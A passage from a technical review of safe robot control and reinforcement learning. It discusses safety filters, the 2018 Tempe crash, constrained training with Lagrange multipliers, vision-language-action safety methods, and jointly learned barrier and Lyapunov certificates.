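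The study is evidence against only one way of adding safety late, because the observation filter was also added late and it worked. However, the observation filter doesn't guarantee safety, which still depends on how the policy reacts to the situation the filter presents. Zongo and Wei concede that a regulator who requires a proof might prefer the action filter. They also suggest that a barrier function trained together with the policy might avoid the mismatch, but they didn't test one.

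### Braking held back in Tempe

If a safety system overrides the task controller at the wrong moment, engineers may weaken the safety system. On 18 March 2018, a test vehicle run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings on the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

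The vehicle's software treated a situation as an emergency if it called for braking harder than 7 m/s² or for a very abrupt change in braking. On detecting an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the human operator took over, but it did not alert the operator during that second. According to Uber, the delay was meant to prevent false alarms from causing extreme manoeuvres. If a collision was still avoidable after the second, the vehicle would brake as hard as its limits allowed. If not, it would sound an alert and slow down gradually, without braking hard to lessen the impact.

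The sensors first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and it discarded the record of her previous movements with each change, so it failed to predict that she would cross the vehicle's path. It detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, when the vehicle was travelling at 43 mph. The suppression ended with 0.2 seconds left, and the vehicle hit her at 39 mph.

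The speeds in the NTSB's timeline imply that the vehicle had about 22 m left when it recognised the emergency. At 7 m/s² it needed about 27 m to stop, so braking at that limit without the delay would have reduced the impact speed but not avoided the collision. Earlier recognition would have helped more. Uber said its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact (Fortune, 2019).

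The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by her phone, and listed Uber's inadequate safety risk assessment among the contributing factors. It also found that Uber had increased the risk by ruling out hard braking when a crash was unavoidable, and by switching off the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking without fully replacing them. The Volvo's own system was a separate safety system and the NTSB wanted it on, so the crash doesn't show that such systems are a mistake. It does show that merely expecting false alarms can make a car less safe, since the engineers delayed the brakes because they expected them.

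### A proof that the two can be separate

In a 2025 paper, Oh, Nguyen, Hu and Fisac proved that, under ideal conditions, adding a safety filter need not reduce performance in the long run, provided that the policy trains with the filter in place.

A Markov decision process models the robot's world. It consists of the possible states x and actions u, the probability of each next state after an action, a reward r(x, u) for each step, and a discount factor β below 1 for later rewards. Some states are failures, and a hard constraint requires the probability of ever reaching one to be zero.

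Let Ω be the largest set of states from which some policy can avoid failure forever. In a state x in Ω, an action is safe if every next state it could lead to is also in Ω. A perfect filter φ takes the state and the proposed action and returns the action that the robot carries out. It has two properties:

- φ(x, u) is always a safe action.
- φ(x, u) = u whenever u is already safe.

In the filtered decision process, this filter is part of the environment. The policy may propose any action u, but the next state and the reward depend on the filtered action φ(x, u). For the learning algorithm, a forbidden action is therefore just one whose effect differs from what it would be without the filter.

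The theorem makes three claims:

1. Whatever the policy proposes during training, the robot never leaves Ω.
2. A learning algorithm that is guaranteed to converge on ordinary decision processes of this kind, with fixed rules and bounded rewards, also converges on the filtered one.
3. If a policy comes within ε of the best possible total reward in the filtered process, then the same policy with the same filter comes within ε of the best policy that never risks failure in the original process.

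The first claim follows from the filter's definition, because the robot starts in Ω and every action it carries out keeps it there. The usual convergence proofs apply to the second claim because the filtered process still has fixed rules and bounded rewards. These proofs also require the algorithm to meet its other conditions, such as trying out enough actions.

The proof of the third claim compares two equations. Let W(x) be the highest total reward that a policy can expect from state x. In the filtered process, W satisfies

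W(x) = best over all u of { r(x, φ(x, u)) + β × expected W(next state) }

where the next state is the one that follows φ(x, u). For a robot that considers only safe actions and has no filter, the equation is

W(x) = best over safe u of { r(x, u) + β × expected W(next state) }

Both equations allow the robot to take the same actions. The filter's first property ensures that it outputs only safe actions, and the second ensures that the policy can get any safe action through by proposing it. In the warehouse, the robot in the aisle can propose going forward or back, and the filter turns both into going back. A robot limited to safe actions without the filter could also only go back.

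Each equation has exactly one bounded solution. If we put two different guesses for W into the right-hand side, the results differ by at most β times the difference between the guesses, so repeating the calculation brings any two guesses together. The best achievable reward is therefore the same in both cases. A policy also earns the same reward in the filtered process as in the real world with the filter attached, because the robot carries out the same actions. The third claim follows from these two facts.

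The proof holds regardless of which safe action replaces a forbidden one. In the warehouse, the best policy is to avoid the aisle, whether the filter makes the robot wait or sends it back. But with a fixed controller, the choice of replacement can determine whether the robot gets stuck.

Oh and colleagues describe the policy as unaware of the filter, and it receives no information about the filter. But unlike the first warehouse controller, it trains with the filter active throughout. The theorem doesn't cover a policy that trains without the filter and has it added only at deployment.

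### Tests in Safety Gymnasium

Oh and colleagues tested the idea in Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated tasks for safe reinforcement learning. In one task, a small car had to reach a goal inside a walled square with four pillars. In the other, it had to drive fast along the edge of a circle inside a walled square. Touching a pillar or crossing a wall was a violation.

Neither filter was perfect, so the experiments tested approximations of the theorem's conditions. One filter relied on a learned safety value function. The other simulated the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of a learned fallback policy, and accepted the action only if the car came to a stop within those steps. Since a stopped car is safe in these tasks, the second filter does guarantee safety. The comparison methods were an algorithm that limits expected violations and an unfiltered one that ends a run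 after a violation. Each method was trained five times, from different random starting points.

With the stopping filter, the car committed no violations during training in either task. The value-based filter allowed some violations, but fewer than either comparison method. Both filtered policies reached the goal as efficiently as the unfiltered one. In the circle task, the stopping filter produced the highest reward and the fastest learning. Oh and colleagues suggest that the filter prevented risky attempts near the wall, which left more training time for useful ones.

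The safety policy behind the filters also had to be trained, however. It trained for two million steps, while the task policies trained for 100,000 steps on the goal task and 150,000 on the circle task. The violation counts cover only the task policies' training. For the value-based filter, the researchers tried several thresholds and kept the one with the highest reward and fewest violations, so task performance slightly influenced the filter. They also didn't train a policy without a filter and add one afterwards, which would have measured how much training with the filter helped.

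### What the theorem takes for granted

The filter has to use Ω, the largest safe set. The same proof holds for a filter that uses a smaller invariant set, but the result is only the best policy that stays inside that set. Suppose the warehouse filter also wrongly rules out the five-step route, leaving one of eight steps. The lowest possible cost rises from 4.1 to 5.7, and more training can't lower it. According to Oh and colleagues, computing Ω exactly becomes impractical beyond about six state variables, and their tasks had 40 and 72 sensor readings. Errors in a learned model also distort the set. When Nakamura and colleagues trained their simulated car's world model without any right turns, the filter rejected states from which the car could have escaped by turning right.

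A perfect filter also never intervenes unnecessarily. The barrier filter in the first pillar example did, cutting the robot's speed from 5.8 to 1.8 m/s with 1.74 m still to spare. At the original speed, the robot would have used only 0.58 m of that in a tenth of a second, so a perfect filter acting ten times a second would have allowed the command. But a perfect filter may wait until the last moment and then change the command abruptly, which Nakamura and colleagues list as a limitation of their own filter. Engineers who want gentle corrections therefore give up part of what the theorem guarantees.

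The robot must start in Ω, and nothing outside the model may push it out. Outside Ω, no policy can guarantee safety, with or without a filter. The Tempe vehicle was outside Ω when it recognised the emergency, at least if it could only brake within its own limit.

The environment, the reward and the filter all have to stay the same. A robot that moves to a slippery floor needs a new safe set, and probably a new policy. If several robots learn at the same time, each robot's environment includes the others, so it changes as they learn.

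Finally, the theorem covers the policy that training approaches in the limit, and training always stops earlier. The filter can speed up learning, as it did on the circle, but it can also remove useful information. If it replaces every forbidden action with the same fallback, small changes to a forbidden proposal have no effect, so the algorithm gets no information about which changes would be improvements. Oh and colleagues leave open how fast algorithms learn under a filter. Convergence with the filter is guaranteed only for algorithms that already have a convergence guarantee without it, and deep reinforcement learning, which represents the policy as a neural network, usually doesn't.

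### Where joint learning still has something to offer

Engineers have little reason to learn the controller and the safety filter together if they can compute a safe set close to the largest possible one and retrain the controller with the filter in place. Designing the two separately then gives nearly the same performance and is easier to check. Poor performance after adding a filter to an existing controller doesn't by itself justify joint learning, because retraining the controller with the same filter is simpler and may be enough.

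The case for joint learning is stronger when the safe set is smaller than it could be. Enlarging it everywhere may be impractical, but the task determines where the extra room would be useful. A method that adjusts the controller and the safe set together can enlarge the set along the five-step route and skip corners of the warehouse that the robot never visits.

A filter learned from data gives another reason, because the task policy determines which states the robot visits. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner with 16 state variables, Lavanakul and colleagues found that the trained policy took the robot into different states from those the filter had trained on. The filter then allowed about as many violations as the joint method, losing the advantage it had shown on the cart. For the block-lifting task, Nakamura and colleagues trained the world model mostly on runs of the task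 policy that the filter would later correct. This reduces the mismatch but makes the filter more dependent on the task.

Joint learning can also help when the filter has to act early and smoothly. The filter's settings then affect both the safety margin and the speed of the task, so settings that suit one policy may suit another poorly. But if the task controller is a human operator or a sealed product, only the filter can adapt. Engineers can still tune it to the operator's behavior, but they have to check it again whenever the operator changes.

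## How can the task controller and its safety limits be trained together?

The simplest joint method has no filter. The designer subtracts a penalty from the robot's reward whenever it breaks the safety rule, and the learning algorithm maximises

reward − λ × cost

One method is to penalize the controller for each safety violation during training, with a weight λ that sets the size of the penalty. This works with any robot that learns by trial and error, but somebody has to choose λ.

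### The price of a violation

A warehouse robot might incur one point of cost for every second it spends within half a metre of a worker. It can learn a fast way of working, which earns a reward of 100 per shift at a cost of 40, or a careful way, which earns 85 at a cost of 10. The careful way gives up 15 points of reward to avoid 30 points of cost, so it scores higher only if λ, the weight on cost, is above 0.5. If an engineer guesses 0.3, the robot always works the fast way, but a guess of 0.6 makes it careful. If the warehouse later doubles the reward for deliveries, the threshold rises to 1. A robot retrained with λ = 0.6 then works the fast way, although the danger to the workers hasn't changed.

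Most engineers would find it easier to say how much violation they can accept than how many deliveries a violation is worth. A constrained Markov decision process lets them do so. It adds a cost and a budget to the ordinary decision process, and the policy has to

maximise expected total reward subject to expected total cost ≤ budget

The algorithm now finds λ itself. After each round of training it compares the policy's average cost with the budget and updates the price:

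λ ← max(0, λ + η(cost − budget))

Here η is a small step size. If the average cost is 30, the budget is 25 and η = 0.01, λ rises by 0.01 × (30 − 25) = 0.05, and the policy continues training with the larger λ. Once the average cost falls below the budget, λ falls too. The maximum with zero keeps λ from becoming negative, because a negative λ would reward violations. λ is called a Lagrange multiplier. Lavanakul and colleagues used a method of this type as the joint method in their comparison with safety filters.

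This is co-learning in a weak sense. The price and the policy shape each other, but the safety rule and the budget stay fixed.

The value of λ can also overshoot. Suppose λ starts at zero in the warehouse example, with the same budget and step size, and the robot relearns its job completely after every update. It works the fast way at first, so λ rises by 0.15 per update until it reaches 0.60. The robot then switches to the careful way, λ drops to 0.45, and the robot switches back. Its cost alternates forever between 40 and 10. Real policies change more gradually, but *ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) still lists oscillation among the method's well-known weaknesses, along with sensitivity to settings such as η.

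### What an average allows

The best solution within the warehouse's safety limit is to work the fast way on half the shifts and the careful way on the others. The robot then averages exactly 25 seconds per shift too close to people and earns an average reward of 92.5, but on half the shifts it spends 40 seconds too close. Similarly, a limit of 0.01 collisions per run allows a collision in one of every hundred runs. Such a limit applies to the average over all runs, so it can't rule out a violation in any particular run.

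Many of these methods also discount later costs, as they discount later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a collision after 300 steps counts about a twentieth as much as one at the start.

Setting the budget to zero would close the gap in principle, because a cost that is never negative can average zero only if violations practically never happen. But then cost − budget is never negative either, so the penalty weight λ can never fall. Every violation early in training, when the policy is still poor, raises λ permanently, and the robot may end up too cautious to do its job.

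### Robots that follow written instructions

Several groups have recently applied constrained training to vision-language-action models (VLAs), large neural networks that take camera images and an instruction in ordinary language and output a robot's movements. In *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained one with limits on unsafe behaviour. According to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), they also deliberately provoked unsafe behaviour so that the model had violations to learn from.

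*SafeDojo* (2026) compares SafeVLA with several alternatives, including a new method, on a simulated arm that must move objects without touching nearby obstacles. Every method started from the same VLA, which had learned from collision-free demonstrations. The table gives averages over 16 tasks with obstacles close to the target object. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Method | Tasks completed | Completed without contact | Share of completions with a contact |
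|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 52.1% | 39.0% | 25% |
| Starting model with a barrier filter | 32.4% | 28.5% | 12% |
| Further training on reward only | 54.1% | 39.9% | 26% |
| SafeVLA | 54.3% | 45.0% | 17% |
| SafeDojo | 64.5% | 53.3% | 17% |

Compared with training on reward alone, SafeVLA raised the rate of safe completions by five percentage points without reducing the number of completed tasks. With the filter, the robot completed tasks more safely but much less often. The filter came from *VLSA* (2025), which argues for filters on the grounds that reinforcement learning treats safety as a soft objective and has no explicit mechanism to enforce limits while the robot runs. The table doesn't refute that argument, since a filter can prevent collisions in runs that the robot never finishes. The figures also come from the developers of a rival method.

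SafeDojo trains the policy on imagined video, so the robot doesn't have to risk real collisions. For each starting scene, the policy proposes 16 sequences of movements, and a learned video model predicts what the camera would show. One network scores the predicted images for task success. Another estimates the probability of contact at each step, and the cost is the average probability over the 16 riskiest steps. The algorithm normalises rewards and costs separately across the 16 sequences, then makes a sequence more likely if its normalised reward minus λ times its normalised cost is high. The multiplier λ follows the update rule above, with a budget of 0.2 and a step size of 0.05.

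SafeDojo led to fewer contacts than training on reward alone, but the share of completed tasks that involved contact was the same as for SafeVLA. SafeDojo therefore had more safe completions than SafeVLA because it finished more tasks. When the obstacles were further away, along the arm's path, the two methods had almost the same rate of safe completion (49.6% for SafeDojo and 49.5% for SafeVLA).

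The developers still had to guess a starting weight for the multiplier λ, because training lasted only 20 to 100 updates, which left little time to correct a poor choice. On one task, the rate of safe completions was 58% when λ started at 0.2, but 38% when it started at 0.1 and 26% when it started at 0.6. Letting λ change during training also made little difference to safe completions on that task. With a starting value of 0.3, the rate was 48%, compared with 46% when λ was fixed, while total completions fell from 68% to 60%. Removing the contact estimate reduced safe completions to 38%, so having a safety signal mattered more than adapting its weight.

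At the end of training, the average predicted cost was 0.101, about half the budget. The developers warn that this doesn't show the policy meets the original limit in use, because the images and contact estimates come from learned models. On real robot arms, the policy completed 76% of runs across five tasks, and 70% without contact. This was the best result among the methods they tried, but the number of trials was modest.

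Tayal and Nambi apply no penalty where the robot isn't in danger. They train a safety critic, a network that estimates the worst safety margin the robot will face after an action, even if it then acts as safely as it can. If the estimate is above a small threshold, the policy learns from the task reward alone. Otherwise, the policy learns only to raise the safety estimate. A multiplier still controls how strongly the policy learns from dangerous states, but it has no effect in safe ones. The critic and the policy train together, which keeps the critic accurate in the states that the policy currently visits.

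To estimate safety margins from camera images, Tayal and Nambi had another model rate each image on questions such as how close the nearest obstacle is and how much room there is to manoeuvre. They then calibrated the ratings against a single label per run, which records whether anything unsafe happened. Across five navigation and manipulation benchmarks, their method's safety cost was on average 57% lower than SafeVLA's and its success rate 13 percentage points higher. The safety cost was not zero, so violations still occurred. The trained policy also runs without a filter, so nothing catches mistakes it learned from the critic.

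### Tuning a controller and its filter as one

The filter itself can trap some robots, as it did behind the round obstacle. To remove such traps, Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026) keep the barrier filter in place throughout training and adjust it together with the task controller (*Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*). In their model, the filter keeps the robot safe at every stage of training, so the training objective only has to measure performance.

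The robot is linear, x′ = Ax + Bu, and so is its task controller, k(x) = −Kx. The filter solves

minimise (u − k(x))ᵀG(u − k(x)) subject to h′(x, u) ≥ −αh(x)

Training adjusts three things:

- K, the feedback gain, determines how strongly the controller reacts to each kind of error.
- G, the filter weighting, determines how much each kind of correction counts. The standard filter weights them all equally.
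- α, the barrier slope, determines how early the filter intervenes.

Changing K or G can remove a trap, but changing α can't. In the round-obstacle example, reducing the weight on sideways errors from 6 to below 3 freed the robot but made it slower to centre itself on open floor.

Adjusting G avoids this loss. Let g be the weight on vertical corrections divided by the weight on sideways ones. The filter's formula implies that a small sideways offset near the top grows at a rate of 3g − 6 per second. The offset therefore shrinks when the weights are equal (g = 1), trapping the robot, but grows when g is above 2, so the robot slides round the obstacle. A lower weight on sideways corrections makes the filter push the robot partly to the side instead of straight away from the surface. On open floor, where the filter is inactive, the robot moves exactly as before. This example isn't in the paper,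 but it shows why it can help to let an optimiser adjust both parts.

#### The cost of getting stuck

Chen and colleagues score each simulated run of T seconds, with the goal at the origin, by

‖x(T)‖² + 0.1 × ∫₀ᵀ ‖x(t)‖² dt

The first term is the squared distance from the goal at the end, and the second adds up the squared distance along the way. If a robot gets stuck at (0, 4.5), the first term is 20.25 and the other grows by about 2 per second while it waits, so getting stuck is heavily penalized.

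Each training step simulates the filtered robot from 512 random starting positions inside the safe set, in time steps of 0.02 s. Because the filter has an explicit formula, the program can calculate how a small change in each parameter would affect the average cost. It then adjusts all the parameters at once to lower the cost.

#### Keeping every version stable

A training update could produce a gain K that drives the robot away from its goal even without obstacles. The cost could then become enormous, and training might not recover. Chen and colleagues therefore require every version of the task controller to be stabilising, meaning that without the filter it would bring the robot to the goal from anywhere.

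A linear controller is stabilising exactly when some Lyapunov function V = xᵀPx always decreases, where P is a positive definite matrix. In matrix form, this requires

(A − BK)ᵀP + P(A − BK) ≺ 0

where ≺ 0 means that the matrix is negative definite. The condition is awkward because it multiplies two unknowns, K and P. With the new unknowns Q = P⁻¹ and Y = KQ, it becomes

AQ + QAᵀ − BY − YᵀBᵀ ≺ 0

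which is linear in both. Training adjusts Q and Y and recovers the gain as K = YQ⁻¹.

Chen and colleagues turn this into ordinary inequalities using a classical test. A symmetric matrix is positive definite exactly when the determinants of its top-left 1×1 block, 2×2 block and so on are all positive. For a robot with two position coordinates and two commands, this gives seven inequalities: two for the stability condition, two for Q, two for the filter weighting, and one that keeps α positive.

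Each update may reduce the margin in any of these inequalities by at most a fixed fraction, such as a tenth. This applies the same barrier condition to the controller's parameters instead of the robot's position. If training starts from a stabilising controller and the steps are small enough, every later version is stabilising too, even if 512 runs give only a rough estimate of the best direction. An engineer can therefore stop training at any point. But the guarantee covers the task controller without its filter, and it doesn't prove that the filtered robot reaches its goal from every start.

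#### Three obstacle experiments

All three experiments used the simplest robot, x′ = u, in the plane.

- In a round room without obstacles, the initial controller and filter produced two undesired equilibria on the wall, one of them a trap. After training, Chen and colleagues observed none, and every simulated robot reached the goal.
- With one round obstacle, some robots were initially caught in a trap on its edge. After training, all the simulated robots reached the goal, and their paths suggested a single unstable rest point. This is the best possible outcome for a continuous controller.
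- With five elliptical obstacles in a rectangular workspace, there were initially three traps and one unstable rest point. After training, undesired equilibria remained but all were unstable, and every sampled start led to the goal.

For the third experiment, the researchers merged all the barrier functions into one smooth function that is never larger than the smallest of them. This speeds up the simulations but makes the safe set slightly smaller. Where two barrier values are equal, the merged value is about 0.14 lower than either.

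The results are good but limited. The stability method requires a linear robot with a linear controller, and the experiments used a robot without drift, inertia or motor limits. The cost function doesn't penalize effort, so it doesn't discourage very large commands. The safe set also stays fixed, so the method can't give the robot extra room where the task requires it. Chen and colleagues report no comparison with training K alone, so the experiments don't show how much the joint adjustment contributed. The experiments also can't rule out a small trap that none of the sampled starts led into.

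### Learning the model, the filter and the policy

Chen and colleagues assume that the engineer knows how the robot moves and can write down h. Dyna-SAuR, a method by Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, needs only a definition of failure and some initial data. It repeats three steps:

1. Train a model of the robot's motion on all the data so far. The model consists of seven neural networks, and where they disagree, the algorithm treats its predictions as uncertain.
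2. Train a safety filter entirely inside the model. The filter learns to avoid both failures and uncertain regions.
3. Train the task policy with the filter switched on, using both the model and the actual environment. The new data go into the next version of the model.

As the data accumulate, the model becomes reliable in more places and the filter can let the robot enter them, so the safe region grows during training, unlike the fixed safe set of Chen and colleagues.

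Eisele and colleagues' filter, like that of Lavanakul and colleagues, learns a linear inequality for each state, which it represents as an arrow of length at most 1. The arrow points toward the safe actions, and a longer arrow forbids more actions. For a cart that accepts forces between −1 and 1, an arrow of length 0.75 pointing right permits only forces of 0.5 or more, while one of length 0.25 permits forces of −0.5 or more. When the algorithm instead learned the inequality's coefficients directly, it failed to find a reliable filter.

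The filter earns one point for each step the robot stays in a safe state that the model predicts well. If the robot leaves that region, the filter loses 100 points and the run ends. A separate penalty on the length of the arrow discourages the filter from forbidding more than necessary. Without this penalty, the filter still prevented failures on the cart, but the robot did its task less well.

The task policy also influences the filter. Half of the filter's practice runs use actions from the latest task policy with some random variation, and the other half use purely random actions. Many runs start from states where the robot was earning high rewards, because an overcautious filter would reduce task performance most there. The policy, in turn, loses reward in proportion to how much the filter changes its actions, so it learns to propose actions that the filter accepts.

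Eisele and colleagues tested Dyna-SAuR on two simulated robots, with ten training runs each. One was a cart that had to move to a target position while balancing a pole. The other was a two-legged walker with 17 state variables and six motors, which had to walk quickly without falling. On both, Dyna-SAuR had at least a hundred times fewer failures during training than the methods they compared it with, including one that adjusts a multiplier. On the cart, it failed at most once per training run. It also earned the highest reward of the safe methods on the cart and matched the multiplier method on the walker, although a method that ignored safety earned more reward on both.

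The initial data explain part of this success. They amounted to 30,000 steps for the cart and four million for the walker, a hundred times as many as one round of policy training collects. They came from controllers that could already keep the robots upright, although the researchers varied the actions at random to cover more situations. The multiplier method trained for the same number of steps before the failure count began, but it had to learn from its own attempts. The comparison therefore shows how well Dyna-SAuR does when it starts with a working controller, but is weaker evidence of how it would do without one.

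On the walker, performance soon stopped improving, and Eisele and colleagues acknowledge that the safe region expands slowly when there are many state variables. They didn't test the method on a physical robot.

### Taking turns

Eisele and colleagues describe the filter and policy as learning concurrently, but their algorithm trains only one at a time and keeps the other fixed.

Xiong, Lawson and colleagues (2023), in *Co-learning Planning and Control Policies Constrained by Differentiable Logic Specifications*, likewise alternated between training a planner and training a controller. The planner chooses a series of waypoints that takes the robot to certain places and around obstacles, and the controller moves the robot from one waypoint to the next. The planner's reward depends on how quickly the controller can follow its path, and the controller trains on the waypoints that the planner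 currently chooses. If both change at once, each trains with an outdated version of the other. Xiong and colleagues warn that this can make training unstable, although they didn't test it.

For example, suppose a policy and a filter should together keep a robot exactly 1 m from people. The policy leaves some clearance, the filter adds more, and both amounts start at zero. If an algorithm corrects each for the whole shortfall at the same time, each adds 1 m and the robot stays 2 m away. The next correction removes 1 m from each, the total returns to zero, and the cycle repeats forever. If the algorithm corrects the policy first, the filter needs no change.

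Smaller steps would also solve this problem. If the algorithm corrected each part for half the shortfall, the total would reach 1 m in one update. Simultaneous updates are therefore not always unstable. Chen and colleagues update the gain, the weighting and the slope together, but they adjust all three to reduce the same cost function, and their limit on the step size accounts for the combined change.

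Xiong and colleagues tested whether the planner and the controller should learn from each other. For comparison, they trained the planner without feedback from the controller, and the controller on random goals. Across five tasks and two simulated robots, success rates ranged from 73% to 91% with separate training and from 96% to 99% with co-learning. The co-trained robots also finished sooner. A real wheeled robot succeeded in 4 of 12 runs with separate training and 11 of 12 with co-learning.

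Updating λ and the policy in turn doesn't prevent every oscillation. The warehouse example used alternating updates, and the robot still switched endlessly between its two ways of working. A smaller η would shrink the swings in λ, but neither way of working has a cost of exactly 25, so the switching would continue unless the policy could mix the two.

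## How can a robot learn proofs of safety and of reaching its goal together?

Chen and colleagues tested their jointly tuned controllers from sampled starting positions, so they could have missed a small trap between the samples. Certificates can rule out such traps. If a barrier function h and a Lyapunov function V both meet their conditions at every state of a region under one controller, a robot that starts there stays safe and reaches its goal. It is hard to find an h and a V whose conditions one controller can satisfy, and then to check those conditions at every state instead of a sample.

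### When two valid certificates don't fit together

A valid CBF and a valid CLF each guarantee that every state has an action satisfying that function's own condition, but there may be no action that satisfies both. At the top of the round obstacle, for instance, no such action exists.

Dai, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Verification and Synthesis of Compatible Control Lyapunov and Control Barrier Functions*, call V and h compatible if, at every state in the region they cover, one action within the motors' limits satisfies both

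V′(x, u) ≤ −γ(V(x)) and h′(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x))

The region consists of the states where h is at least zero and V is below a chosen level. A robot that always takes such an action never leaves the region and keeps approaching the goal, so the region contains no undesired equilibria. (Reis and Aguiar use "compatible" for a different property, which allows unstable ones.)

The level of V determines how much the proof covers. In the round-obstacle example, V is 10.1 at the top of the obstacle, so the level has to be lower. A level of 10 works if the robot has no speed limit. But with λ₁ = 6, the region reaches only 1.8 m to either side of the goal and leaves out a robot at (4, 0) that has a clear path. With λ₁ = 1 and the same level, the region reaches 4.5 m to either side and includes that robot.

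A speed limit would shrink this larger region. Where the region's boundary meets the obstacle, V is 10 and must fall at 10 per second if γ(V) = V. The robot can lower V there only by sliding along the obstacle, which would require a speed of about 14 m/s. Dai and colleagues therefore include the motors' limits in the definition.

### Checking a pair

Dai and colleagues check compatibility by searching for a contradiction between the conditions, because a direct check would require finding a suitable action at each of infinitely many states. In the cruise-control example with a gap of 41 m, the progress condition requires u ≥ 1 and the barrier condition requires u ≤ 0.5. Rewriting the first as −u ≤ −1 and adding it to the second gives 0 ≤ −0.5, which is false, so no u satisfies both.

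Farkas' lemma, a standard result about linear inequalities, guarantees such a contradiction whenever no action satisfies all the conditions. Finding it may require multiplying each inequality by a non-negative weight before adding them. V and h are therefore compatible exactly when no state in the region has weights that produce a contradiction.

If the robot's dynamics, V and h are all polynomials, a computer can try to prove this using sums of squares. For instance, x² − 2x + 2 equals (x − 1)² + 1, so it can't be negative. The same idea, applied to polynomials in the state and the weights together, can show that no contradiction exists. In principle the test is exact, but it may need polynomials of very high degree. Dai and colleagues use a simpler version with low-degree polynomials, so the pair may still be compatible if the search fails.

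Earlier methods looked for a polynomial controller that satisfied both conditions, so they could miss a compatible pair that needed another kind of controller. Dai and colleagues check compatibility without needing a controller. They also construct compatible pairs by alternately updating the proof and the two functions to enlarge the region. In simulation, a quadrotor drone with 13 state variables used one of these pairs to reach its goal from several starting states without hitting the ground.

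### Merging two certificates into one

*Formal Verification of Control Lyapunov-Barrier Functions for Safe Stabilization with Bounded Controls* (Liu, 2025) sets weaker conditions on the pair. Some action must lower V at every safe state other than the goal, but that action needs to move the robot inwards only when the robot is at the edge of the safe set. Liu checks these conditions with the solver dReal, which can handle functions such as sines as well as polynomials.

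A pair that passes can be merged into one function. Liu scales h so that the safe set is h ≤ 1, and defines

W(x) = (1 − b(x))V(x) + b(x)h(x)

where b rises smoothly from 0 inside the safe set to 1 at its edge. W therefore equals V well inside the set and h at the edge, and some action lowers it everywhere except at the goal. Because W is 1 at the edge and the robot always lowers it, the robot can't leave. Known formulas turn W into a controller that respects the motor limits. On two small examples, Liu's method was less restrictive than a sum-of-squares method.

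*A Converse Control Lyapunov Theorem for Joint Safety and Stability* (2025) shows that a pair V and h of this kind always yields a smooth controller that keeps the robot safe and brings it to the goal. By the rubber-band argument, no such controller works from every starting position around a pillar. The certified set therefore has to leave out some safe positions behind the pillar, whichever V and h are chosen.

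If the safety and goal-reaching conditions are compatible in only part of the safe set, a controller can put safety first in the rest. For systems with a single input, *Universal Formula Families for Safe Stabilization of Single-Input Nonlinear Systems* (2026) gives a control law that keeps the robot safe and drives it towards the edge of the safe set. The controller resumes progress towards the goal once the robot reaches states where the two conditions are compatible.

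### Training the controller with its certificates

All these methods start from candidate functions that somebody has to supply. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Certificates for Safe Control Policies*, trained neural networks for the controller, the barrier function and a Lyapunov-like function at the same time. In the notation used so far (they write the barrier with the opposite sign), the three networks should satisfy these conditions:

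- h ≥ 0 at every state where the robot may start.
- h < 0 at every unsafe state.
- h′ ≥ −h at every state, under the controller's action.
- V reaches zero inside the goal region and is positive everywhere outside it.
- V′ ≤ −V at every state, under the controller's action.

Training then goes as follows:

1. Draw random states. Jin and colleagues used 500 from the whole state space and 500 each from the starting, unsafe and goal regions.
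2. Calculate the controller's action at each state, and from the known dynamics the rates h′ and V′.
3. Measure how badly the networks violate each condition. A satisfied condition contributes zero.
4. Add up the violations to get the loss, and calculate how it would change with each parameter of all three networks.
5. Change all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeat.

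For example, suppose a robot moves on a line with x′ = u, and V = x². The condition V′ ≤ −V gives one term of the loss, max(0, V′ + V). At x = 1, V is 1 and V′ = 2xu = 2u. The controller u = −2x gives V′ = −4 and a loss of max(0, −3) = 0, while u = −0.25x gives V′ = −0.5 and a loss of 0.5.

For a controller u = −cx with c below 0.5, the loss at this state is 1 − 2c. The loss falls by 2 for each unit increase in c, so with a step size of 0.1, each training step raises c by 0.2. Two steps take c from 0.25 to 0.45 and then to 0.65, where the loss is zero.

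Training could also have removed the violation by changing V. With V = x⁴ and the original slow controller, V′ = 4x³ × (−0.25x) = −x⁴, which equals −V. The loss is then zero, though the robot moves no faster than before. Training on the shared loss therefore lets the controller and its certificates adapt to each other, but only toward a proof that the robot arrives. A designer who wants the robot to arrive quickly has to add another term, such as a reward.

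If the jointly trained controller satisfies the conditions on h and V at every state, the conditions are also compatible, because the controller's action at each state satisfies both.

Jin and colleagues tried the method on four simulated systems: a pendulum, a cart balancing a pole, a wheeled vehicle following a path and a drone flying in a vertical plane. For the pendulum and the cart, they also trained controllers with V alone. These controllers reached the goal but passed through unsafe states, which happened in four of the five runs shown for the cart. With h included, all the runs shown were safe and reached the goal.

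#### Gaps in the original loss

Ideally, the loss would measure the worst violation of each condition, but finding the worst state takes a lot of computation, so Jin and colleagues average over the sampled states. They take the average before replacing negative values with zero, so negative values at some states can cancel out violations at others. Suppose the robot on the line has V′ + V = 0.5 at x = 1 and −3 at x = −1, because the controller is slow on one side and fast on the other. The average is −1.25, so the loss is zero even though the condition fails at x = 1. Later methods replace negative values with zero at each state before adding up the results.

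The loss also doesn't keep V above zero outside the goal region. If V were zero everywhere, its loss would be zero and it would prove nothing. Pauli and Barreau (2026), in *Joint Learning of Control Lyapunov Functions and Controllers via Stable-by-Design Surrogates*, rule this out with a network that always maps states that are far apart to outputs that are far apart. V is the squared distance between the network's outputs for the current state and the goal. With their settings, V is at least a quarter of the squared distance from the current state to the goal, whatever the network learns.

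Only the requirement that V fall then depends on training. For each sampled state, Pauli and Barreau calculate how much they would have to change the robot's motion to make V fall fast enough, and they train V and the controller to minimize this change. Their method has no barrier function, and they tested it on systems with two state variables. After training, someone still has to verify that V falls at every state.

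### Updating the certificate around a learning policy

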